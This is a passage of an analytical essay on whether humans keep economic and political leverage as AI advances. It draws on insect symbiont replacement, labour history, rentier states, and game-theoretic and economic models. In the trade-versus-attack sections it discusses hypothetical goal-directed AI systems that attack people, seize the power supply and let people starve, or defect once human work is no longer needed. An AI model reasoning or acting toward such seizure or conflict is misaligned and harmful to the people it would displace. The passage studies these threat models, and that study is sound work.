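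The condition of the existing partner may explain the difference. Sulcia's genome is small but varies little among cicadas, while Hodgkinia's keeps breaking up. But decay does not always lead to replacement. Most of the Japanese cicadas that still have Hodgkinia seem to have a fragmented version of it, and some aphids have kept a Buchnera that has lost many genes and have not taken on a second partner.

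Switching is also difficult. A new microbe has to survive the insect's defences, find somewhere to live, and get into the eggs. Matsuura and colleagues think reaching the eggs may have been a serious obstacle for the fungi. Bennett and Moran report that new partners usually settle in different cells from the old partners, which suggests that the insect supports both for a while. Aphid development has come to rely on Buchnera itself, so a new partner could not replace it just by feeding the insect.

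Whether a partner keeps its place therefore seems to depend on whether a usable substitute is available, how hard it is to bring in, and how well the partner still does its job. Nobody has measured how much each factor matters. Surveys of living insects are also biased toward successful switches, because when a partner failed before a substitute arrived, both it and the insect died out.

### How well the comparison fits AI

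No published work seems to have applied the Black Queen hypothesis to AI's need for humans. Mohseni comes closest, using mitochondria and *Monocercomonoides* to answer the objection that very unequal partners often stay together in nature. Mohseni's explanation is that the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one's work or controls its reproduction. In the second case, humans could last only as something like a domesticated species, which is not what people hope for when they say that AI will need us.

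Mohseni also gives a model of leverage over AI systems with their own goals. Suppose an AI could produce 90 percent as much without people as with them. If it didn't care about people and they couldn't harm it, it would give up at most 10 percent of the available resources to keep their cooperation. People might still live as well on that tenth as they did before AI if AI made resources much more productive. Once the AI could produce just as much alone, it would have no reason to give them anything. But the model assumes that AI will become independent as it grows more capable, and the biological cases cannot show that it will.

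*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models population dynamics rather than bargaining. In its model, AI systems that depend on people recover less well from shocks as the human population shrinks. This adds a mechanism to the familiar point that such systems cannot safely wipe people out. Humans can lose this protection once the systems can restore themselves.

The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* describes an article in which Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey compare people and AI to the two organisms that merged to form complex cells. In one possible future, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, humans would provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information. Such a merger might keep people from being replaced, but they could end up with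 little control, like the organism that became mitochondria.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reverse the roles and compare people who hand their work to AI with Buchnera, which lost genes it no longer needed. This seems to fit the Black Queen idea better than AI's need for people does, because people lose skills when something else does the work, while AI systems never had the ability to repair servers. They cite a study in which 19 experienced doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell by 21 percent after 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies. Their own model predicts a sudden collapse in human skill once AI becomes good enough. The evidence for that is weaker, because they fitted the model to each of their four main examples using a single measurement.

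The comparison is weakest where people can refuse. Technicians can stop work and bargain over pay, but the microbes that protect *Prochlorococcus* cannot stop breaking down peroxide without poisoning themselves, and they cannot demand anything in return. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* calls them passive helpers for this reason. But some of what people supply does resemble the peroxide case. People wrote much of the text on the internet for one another, and AI companies benefited from it without having to ask.

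Unlike Hodgkinia, people also need not get worse at their jobs. An earthworm bacterium that both parents pass on still picks up new DNA, and its genome has not shrunk. People can similarly learn from one another and retrain. Their problem is more likely to be a substitute that keeps improving. Losing their jobs to it need not be fatal, either. Buchnera cannot live outside an aphid, but humans lived without AI until very recently and could do so again if they kept the necessary skills and resources.

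Unlike a cicada, a company can also look for a substitute on purpose. Cicada nymphs spend years in soil full of fungi, and more than 30 of the roughly 240 species of this kind of fungus known in Japan attack cicadas. Even so, a switch was possible only after a fungus happened to stop killing its host, and every step had to leave a cicada that could survive and breed. A company can pay for ten years of failed robots and keep its technicians until one works, which could make replacement far faster than anything in the insect record. But the fungus could already make the nutrients when it reached the cicada, while engineers have to build a machine that can do the technicians' job, and that may be very hard.

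Finally, people own data centres and can pass laws that reserve certain work for humans, whereas a bacterium can neither own the insect organ it lives in nor make a rule that keeps fungi out. Ownership and law give people leverage over companies and governments, at least while courts can enforce the rules. That leverage would be less reliable against AI systems that no longer needed people and could ignore the courts.

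The cicadas disprove the claim that an indispensable supplier must keep its place, since a few clear exceptions are enough to disprove a guarantee. They are very weak evidence of how likely people are to lose their place, and no evidence of when. We can't infer from Buchnera's 150 million years that technicians will last, or from Hodgkinia's replacement that they will soon be replaced. A forecast has to be based on the work people do for AI and the machines that might do it instead.

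## What happened when workers, soldiers and taxpayers became less necessary

People have sometimes gone on strike, voted and signed contracts while employers and governments were learning to manage without them. These cases are the best evidence on how much leverage people might keep over the companies and states that run AI. They are less useful for judging leverage over AI systems with their own goals, because the employers and rulers in every case were human.

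### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and that most people have money because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and for more than a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI systems did the work, most people would stop earning wages, and companies would have less reason to serve them.

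Competition would push companies to replace people with AI, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to a faster rival that didn't. Companies can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers but mostly not to AI systems. Some of the damage may start before AI can do a job well, because people who expect the job to disappear stop training for it. That leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation more attractive.

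Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and run the legal system. A government that relies on taxes on wages has to care whether its citizens are educated and productive. It can't treat soldiers and police too badly, since they may refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken these checks while making the state more powerful, for instance through better surveillance. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them, and voting would affect less of what the government did.

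The argument about culture is similar. An ideology that ruined its believers used to die out along with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human believers.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. For example, if people started with 60 percent of output and their income doubled while the economy grew tenfold, their share would fall to 12 percent. In the absolute version, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Rising living standards are therefore evidence against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment.

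Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, which would gain leverage over citizens who depended on it for their living.

Little evidence from AI itself bears on this yet. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though milder ones seemed to become more common over time. But people could keep sound judgment and still find that their government no longer needed their taxes. The thesis is about losing that kind of leverage, and for now the only way to test it is to look at history.

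### Coal miners and the switch to oil

Mitchell (2009) points out in *Carbon democracy* that coal gave workers unusual leverage because it travelled from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals, so miners, railway workers and dockers could cut off a country's energy. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. In March 1890, about 260,000 people stopped work in the coalfields of England and Wales. That month the German Kaiser, shaken by coal strikes the year before, convened an international conference on labour standards. Mitchell thinks the threat of such strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting universal suffrage and the welfare state.

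Oil needed fewer workers than coal to produce the same amount of energy. It flowed through pipelines, and tankers could change destination at sea. From the 1920s, producers exported 60 to 80 percent of the world's oil, while the share for coal settled at about 15 percent. When workers in one place went on strike, companies could often buy oil elsewhere, which made any one group of workers easier to replace. According to Mitchell, American planners sent scarce steel and European aid money to build a pipeline from Saudi Arabia after the Second World War, partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

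Critics have attacked both Mitchell's history and the theory behind it. A reader commenting on the Progressive Economics Forum's *Technology and Democracy (continued)* (2019) objected that cars can't run on coal. On that view, oil would have spread even if no miner had ever gone on strike. A contribution to Energy Humanities' *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 4* credits Mitchell with reviving the study of energy history but attacks his use of actor-network theory, which treats objects as well as people as participants in events. The objection about cars is more damaging, but it is compatible with Mitchell's claim that weakening the miners was one motive among several.

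Cheap oil would weaken miners' leverage whether or not anyone had produced it for that purpose, and the effect could reverse when oil became expensive. British miners struck in early 1974, weeks after oil prices had roughly quadrupled, and the Conservative government called an election over the dispute and lost office. Ten years later, the miners struck for a year and lost. By then the government had stockpiled coal, power stations burned oil instead, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Coal normally generated most of Britain's electricity in both periods, so the country's dependence on it had changed much less than the miners' leverage.

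Oil workers also had leverage, at least where the oil was concentrated. In 1948, strikers in Iraq shut down a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. As in the earlier example of technicians working under threat of punishment, the company made it more dangerous to refuse work, even though nobody had found a substitute for the workers.

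### Dockworkers and the container

In the 1950s, thousands of American dockworkers loaded ships by hand, one barrel or crate at a time. Container shipping began in 1956 and threatened most of that work. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012) compares how two unions responded. The East Coast union resisted and eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers. The West Coast union accepted the machines and asked for payment in return.

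The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let West Coast employers change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. In exchange, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in total. The fund would make up dockworkers' pay if new methods cut their hours, but not if a slump in trade did. The employers also promised not to fire any workers, according to the historian Peter Cole in Marketplace's *Port unions have long bargained over disruptive innovations* (2022).

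Only men already fully registered could benefit. The employers could also hold back up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, so the union was selling some of its power to strike as well as its working rules. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. That is roughly seven times the size of the fund, although the dockworkers also got higher wages and better pensions.

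The number of registered longshoremen on the West Coast fell 46 percent, from 14,016 at the end of 1952 to 7,599 in March 2000, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Longshore, Clerk, and Foreman Registration by Year* (2000). The San Francisco Bay Area lost 80 percent of its longshoremen, while Los Angeles and Long Beach's share of the coast's total rose from 21 to 53 percent. If the employers kept their promise, most of the decline must have come from retirements and reduced hiring. The people who lost most were therefore probably younger men who would otherwise have become dockworkers and who had nobody bargaining for them.

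Then the number of jobs recovered. By December 2022, employers had more than 16,850 registered longshoremen, clerks and foremen, up from 9,690 in March 2000, according to the Pacific Maritime Association. Percentages in its earlier figures imply about 16,400 in 1958, so the workforce is roughly as large as it was before the deal. The association represents employers and has an interest in showing that automation and jobs can grow together. Still, more trade can evidently make up for fewer workers per ton, though it did not always do so. Between 1990 and 1996, cargo rose by 19 percent while the registered workforce fell by 7 percent, according to the association's *1996 Annual Report* (1997).

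A smaller workforce can also have more leverage per person, because more cargo depends on each worker. In 2012 a strike by a few hundred clerks in Southern California affected about $1 billion of trade a day. Reuters' *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal* (2026) reported that employers at Los Angeles and Long Beach averted a strike in November 2026 by reaching a tentative deal with 250 security guards. The guards make up about 2 percent of the ports' workers, but MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reported the employers' warning that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half the cargo. The ports' recent record shipments had included equipment for AI data centres.

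East Coast dockworkers used their leverage in 2024 to slow automation. In October they walked out for three days, their first coastwide strike since 1977. Shipping prices jumped and cargo piled up at about three dozen ports, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). Employers quickly agreed to raise wages 62 percent over six years, taking the top hourly wage from $39 to $63. The two sides did not settle the dispute over automation until January. The union also lobbied President-elect Donald Trump and credited his support with helping it reach a deal.

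Until September 2030, the contract bans port equipment that works without human interaction, and it adds one job for every semi-automated crane. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025), the dockworkers' union, described this as full protection against automation, while Fortune (2025) reported that the ports had gained more freedom to introduce new technology. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* helps explain both descriptions. At a terminal in New Jersey, each worker already operates several cranes by video. The extra jobs there will be in maintenance, and the terminal will still need fewer people than it would with ordinary cranes.

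*Automated Terminals in the United States*, published by Port Economics, Management and Policy, reports that only 7.1 percent of US container terminals were at least partly automated by 2025 and lists union opposition as one obstacle. American dockworkers have therefore delayed their replacement by decades, and they were paid for some of the delay. They could do this because the work had to happen at the port and their union controlled who did it. Few people whose work AI can do on a screen have either advantage.

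### Soldiers, taxes and votes

Governments once needed far more soldiers than they do now. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, compiled army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They looked for, and found, a jump after 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in war, and a drop after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. Before railways, an army of millions would have run out of food. Railways let a state put as much as a tenth of its population in the field. Missiles and guidance systems later let it strike from a distance with fewer people.

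They then replaced the dates with direct measures of the technology. Countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. The evidence for railways is stronger, because governments rarely built extra track in anticipation of war. The missile result could reflect something else about countries that chose to buy missiles.

Onorato and colleagues did not test whether soldiers won political concessions, though they cite research that links mass warfare to progressive taxes and the welfare state. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue in a 2017 paper that elites began to provide public services and take less for themselves so that people would agree to fight (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). They date the rise of the conscript army to the late 18th century, whereas Onorato and colleagues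 find no general jump in army size after the French Revolution in 1789. If mass armies won people concessions, most should have come after the railways.

The thesis also predicts that the concessions will weaken once armies shrink. Taxes on the rich fit this prediction quite well. The top rate of US income tax fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988, and Britain's top rate on earnings fell from 83 percent to 40 percent over about the same period. But governments also cut these rates because they worried about slow growth and capital moving abroad, so the timing is only weak evidence for the thesis.

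Voting rights fit this pattern much less well. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, when it needed young men as soldiers less than at any time in decades. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Military need helped win that right, but 18-year-olds kept the vote after the government ended the draft two years later.

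### States that live on oil

A government can also stop needing its citizens' taxes. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing what its people produce. The oil industry also needs few workers. Mitchell quotes a Lebanese official of the 1940s as saying that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery there.

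Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule in data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. The link held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces demands for a say in government. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, oil wealth may not move people into the industrial and service jobs where they tend to organise and demand more.

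In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that relying on natural resources makes countries more authoritarian. Comparing oil states with other states can mislead, because they may differ in ways unrelated to oil. For example, a country with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries, and so come to rely on oil while also being undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian when they came to rely more on natural resources, and in some of their tests became more democratic.

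In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides could be right about different periods. They found little sign of a curse before the 1970s, while foreign companies still took most of the profits. Then governments in many developing countries took control of their oil, and from about 1980 oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely. Their reading seems the most plausible, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money.

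Even on this reading, the evidence is mostly about whether dictatorships become democratic and less about whether existing democracies survive. Norway had been a democracy for decades when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it still is one. Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled Venezuela's democracy, which dated from 1958, while the country lived largely on oil. Strong institutions seem to help, but two cases are too few to tell how much.

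### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the pattern to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that AI able to do most work would give companies and governments an income that barely depends on people, much as oil does. Schools, hospitals and honest courts currently pay for themselves partly by making workers more productive. Once AI produces most of the income, that reason to fund them disappears, leaving only goodwill or political pressure. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards, so that young people lose their route into a career while senior staff still feel secure.

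The comparison with oil states may understate the danger. Those states still need human soldiers, police and officials, and in some of them the army has overthrown the ruler. AI might eventually do much of the work these people do. Unlike oil, AI can also help a government watch its critics.

In other respects AI looks less dangerous than oil. An oilfield stays in one place and one government can control it, while anyone with suitable hardware can run an AI model once its developer has published it. Drago and Laine build on this by recommending wide access to AI, with tools that make people more useful instead of replacing them. They also want stronger democratic institutions. Wide access might not be enough, though, if most of the income goes to whoever owns the data centres.

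Andersen and Ross's result suggests that people's leverage depends heavily on who collects the income from AI. A government that taxed AI profits heavily would become less dependent on its workers. If the companies kept the profits, the government would still need other tax revenue, and people might keep more leverage over it while losing leverage over the companies. Many countries have no large AI companies to tax. They could lose workers' income tax and get nothing in its place, which would make them more like a country whose oil has run out than a rentier state.

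The Gulf monarchies show what a comfortable form of disempowerment could look like. Many citizens have public-sector jobs and free healthcare and pay little or no income tax, but they have very limited power to choose or remove their rulers. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment, and many people might accept it.

### Rights that outlived the need for them

Retired people are the best counterexample to the thesis. Most no longer have jobs and few could fight in a war, yet governments work hard to please them. In 2010 the British government promised to raise the state pension every year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever was highest. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians who threaten their pensions tend to lose support.

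Former miners in Britain also still vote and draw pensions, although the country's last deep coal mine closed in 2015. A charge on containers was still funding payments to New York dockworkers in 2005, and East Coast shippers still pay a royalty that the dockworkers' union first negotiated in 1960. So people can use leverage while they have it to win gains that last after the leverage is gone.

These rights last partly because they give people the means to defend them. Voters can remove a politician who tries to restrict voting, and a pensioner can sue over a broken contract. The argument from need omits this. People may win the vote because a government needs soldiers, but once they have it, the government also needs their votes.

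Retired people, however, probably could not keep their political power alone. The workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abolished pensions would anger people whose work it needs. If AI replaced workers generally, no such group would remain. Retired people show that an individual can keep political power without being productive, but no modern state has tried to keep a whole population in that position.

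Rights can also disappear while people are still needed. Between 1890 and 1908, states in the American South used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from most Black men, even though the region's farms still relied heavily on Black labour. The Constitution did not protect these voters either, because for decades the federal government did little to enforce it. Their right to vote depended on whether anyone with enough power was willing to defend it, which is a reason to doubt rights that rest on either need or law.

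Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue but matter less. The warning is fair, but it makes the thesis hard to disprove, because continued elections would no longer count against it. Some of the measures they propose would help, such as the share of income that goes to labour and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make with little human involvement. If labour's share fell sharply while governments kept doing what most voters wanted, that would be strong evidence against the thesis.

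### When there is no other job to go to

In each of these cases, people who were no longer needed for one thing were still needed for another. Miners' children found work in factories and offices. Young men the army no longer needed still paid taxes, and employers still had to compete for them. A San Francisco docker who took early retirement lived in an economy that still depended on the work of nearly everyone else.

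Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. A calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, and an AI system can increasingly do both. If they are right, people would lose more leverage than displaced groups did in the past. The dockworkers' bargaining position depended partly on what they could earn elsewhere, and AI that replaced workers generally would lower those earnings for everyone at once. It would also remove the allies who supported displaced groups in the past, such as other unions and the younger workers who defend pensions.

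On the other hand, people would start from a stronger position than most groups in these cases. Miners in 1890 fought for rights that most adults in democracies already have, and unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people own property and can vote. If AI made the economy much larger, supporting everyone would also take a smaller share of output. Governments have kept their pension promises for decades, so they might well keep a promise to support everyone if it were less expensive than pensions.

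How fast AI replaces workers could matter as much as how many jobs it can do. The number of registered longshore workers on the West Coast took nearly half a century to fall by 46 percent, which gave the union time to renegotiate several contracts and most members time to retire. If AI replaced a similar share of workers in five years, far more of them would lose their jobs in mid-career, and they would have perhaps one election to respond. But they would also be a large and angry group of voters at a time when the government still needed many other workers. A slow decline might be more dangerous politically, because too few people would have recently lost their jobs at any one election to force a change.

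The 1960 agreement came four years after the first container ships, when employers still needed thousands of men to load cargo by hand. If the union had waited until 1980, it would have had much less bargaining power. People who want a lasting claim on the income from AI, such as a legal right to a share of the profits, would likewise do better to demand it while companies and governments still need their work.

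## Whether trade would keep humans useful to more capable AI

Miners and dockworkers who lost their jobs could look for others, because no machine could do everything. Even if AI could do every job better than people, there might still be a reason to hire a person. The standard economic argument is that you can benefit from hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. The opportunity cost of a task is what someone gives up by doing it instead of something else. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because her opportunity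 cost of preparing one is lower than Alice's.

The $500 is also Alice's cost of replacing Betty, and it depends on Alice's fees as well as her speed. If Alice's fee fell to $500 an hour, doing her own taxes would cost her only $250, and Betty would have to cut her price or lose the work. Similarly, whether a more capable AI would keep hiring people depends on what else it could do with its resources.

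### Chips, energy and the AI doctor

Unlike Alice, an AI system can get around a shortage of time by copying itself, but the copies still need chips to run on. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything, but argues that the need for chips could be enough to keep most people in well-paid jobs.

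In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 seeing the same patient. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is little. So the human keeps the job, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing it.

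Some readers replied that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for lesser tasks keeps rising. This argument holds only if the more valuable uses don't run out. If so much compute went into engineering that another hour of engineering added only $700, that hour plus a human doctor would be worth $900, and having the AI see the patient would be worth more.

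When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It requires some limit on AI that does not apply to people. He now thinks his argument supports laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

Salib and Goldstein make the same condition more precise with an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining its own servers, but controlling repair robots takes computing time away from finding primes. If it is short of chips, it gains by offering people something like a vaccine formula to tend the servers, because human bodies don't use chips. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for the resource it values most. It would then maintain the servers itself, and its best strategy might be to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

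An energy-limited AI would hire a person only if the person used less energy than the AI would to do the same job. A human body uses about 100 watts around the clock, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. A robot that could do a person's eight-hour shift on less than 300 watts, including its computing, would use less energy than the person uses in a day, even before counting the energy needed to grow the person's food.

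Smith thinks chips are a more likely limit than energy. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. The world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026), compared with about 800 gigawatts for 8 billion human bodies. But an AI system that is short of chips has a strong reason to make more, and could keep doing so until it ran short of energy. Salib and Goldstein point out that the limit could also shift from energy to chips, if a capable AI built fusion reactors and ended the energy shortage.

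### Trade or attack

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that if the law let AI systems with their own goals make contracts and own property, those systems would have more to gain from trading with people than from attacking them.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attacker gets 5,000 if the other side does not attack, and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A trade gives each side only 3, but the two can trade again in the next round, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, trade has given each side 5,001, so peace has become the better choice. But mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting the rights early would convince AI systems that people meant to cooperate.

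The figure of 1,667 treats a payment in the distant future as worth the same as one today. Let d be the present value of receiving 1 in the next round. Trading forever is then worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more rounds. That is true above the threshold. At 0.9995, for example, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds. At 0.999 it never does, because even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000.

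The patience required depends on how long each round lasts. If the two sides trade every day, an AI system that values next year's gains at a little over 80 percent of today's is patient enough. If each round lasts a year, the AI has to discount the future by less than 0.06 percent a year, which takes far more patience than any ordinary investor has. The payoffs are only illustrative, so neither case is a prediction. In general, each round of trade has to be worth more to the AI than what it loses by waiting another round to seize the prize.

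The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose an AI system doesn't discount future gains but sees a 1-in-1,000 chance each round that people will shut it down. It can expect 1,000 rounds of trade, worth 3,000, so it does better by attacking now.

An ending that both sides can foresee is worse. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation depends on the game having no fixed number of rounds, yet in their appendix they solve a three-round game and find that both sides cooperate throughout. Trade is worth 4 a round, or 12 in total, and an attack is worth 10. The result relies on an odd rule that the 10 replaces everything the attacker earned earlier. An AI system that had bought chips in the first two rounds would presumably still have them after attacking in the third, so it would attack and end with 18 instead of 12. People who foresaw this would attack in the second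 round, and the AI, foreseeing that, would attack in the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, removes the cooperation entirely.

An AI system that expected robots to take over the last human jobs by a certain year would be in roughly the position of a player who knows which round of a repeated game is the last. Not knowing the year would help sustain cooperation, because neither side could pick out the last round, but a substantial chance that any given round was the last would lower the value of waiting. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people, so the date is at least uncertain for now.

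Peace also doesn't guarantee people a good deal. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting and should accept any settlement that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, it could expect 76 percent from a war and people could expect 4 percent. Both would still prefer peace, but a settlement could leave people with anything from 4 to 24 percent of the resources.

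Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about groups that can expect to live beside each other indefinitely, but much weaker evidence about cases where one party may soon be able to make everything the other sells.

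They concede that trade would not restrain an AI powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses, and that an AI made rich by trade could do more damage in a later conflict. One of their remedies is a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. That might work, but the protection would come from people's ability to do harm rather than from the value of their work.

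### Work the economy cannot grow without

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what would happen to wages if AI could do all work and people owned it. His model is therefore about leverage over companies and states. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes two assumptions. A finite amount of compute can replicate any kind of human work, including physical work through machines, and the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work,

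work done = human labour + compute used ÷ compute needed to match one worker

The compute needed may be enormous, so the first assumption does not mean that automating a job is worthwhile.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, and the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit unless the economy does more and more of it. He gives producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure as likely examples. The economy can grow indefinitely even if the amount of supplementary work stays fixed. He suggests the arts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and adds that academic economics may be one too.

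His first result is that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI ran the power stations and people did all the repairs, growing compute would let the economy run ever more power stations, but the number of people would not keep up. The shortage of repairs would limit the rest of the economy, and each extra repair would become more valuable until it was worth using compute for repairs too. People might still do repairs alongside the machines, but the economy would no longer rely on people alone for them.

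This is compatible with comparative advantage, which the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo used to explain why countries gain from trade. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory requires only one of the two countries to specialise, so AI and people need not specialise in different work for good. A large enough country makes both goods and sets the price at which they trade. In this model AI is the large country, and its supply of compute keeps growing while the number of workers does not.

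That price limits wages. If the compute needed to match an electrician costs $15 an hour, nobody will pay an electrician more than that. Workers in supplementary jobs that are never automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, because otherwise someone would automate those jobs too. The same limit held down the technicians' pay in the data-centre example, but here it applies to every worker in the economy.

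The ceiling need not be low. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of compute settles at a constant level above zero. Smith is therefore right that compute keeps an opportunity cost however much of it there is, but in this model that cost eventually stops rising. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, which makes each unit of compute more productive. Restrepo's equation for output then implies that wages keep rising, although compute earns a growing share of income.

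Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land or energy were also scarce, people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy to buy them, and might not be able to afford them. The result covers workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal.

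Withholding work would achieve much less than it does now, when machines cannot run any major sector alone. In Restrepo's model, output eventually becomes the sum of what people and compute each contribute. If everyone then stopped working, output would fall only by the amount they had been earning, so a general strike when labour earned 2 percent of income would reduce output by 2 percent. The second premise of the argument for lasting leverage, that no other supplier is as cheap, would still hold for many jobs. The fourth, that the other side loses more when work is withheld than it would by conceding, would be doubtful for any large demand.

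Labour's share of income also has an upper bound:

labour's share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Restrepo's estimates for the human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at the low end, 8 billion brains could perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*), and it puts one H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). Together, the chips could perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations a second. The bound is therefore above 99 percent, so it is almost no help in estimating wages today.

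The bound could fall quickly, however. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how many years after January 2026 the bound would reach two lower levels if the stock kept tripling each year or only doubled.

| Operations per second in one brain | Upper bound on labour's share | Years if compute triples annually | Years if compute doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
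| 10¹⁵ | 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1% | 9 | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 50% | 11 | 18 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1% | 16 | 25 |

The bound applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work, so these figures are not wage forecasts. The bound also depends on how much compute AI needs to do a person's job, which could be very different from what the brain uses. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than a brain, with a tiny fraction of the computing power. If AI could match most workers that efficiently, labour's share would fall sooner than the table shows.

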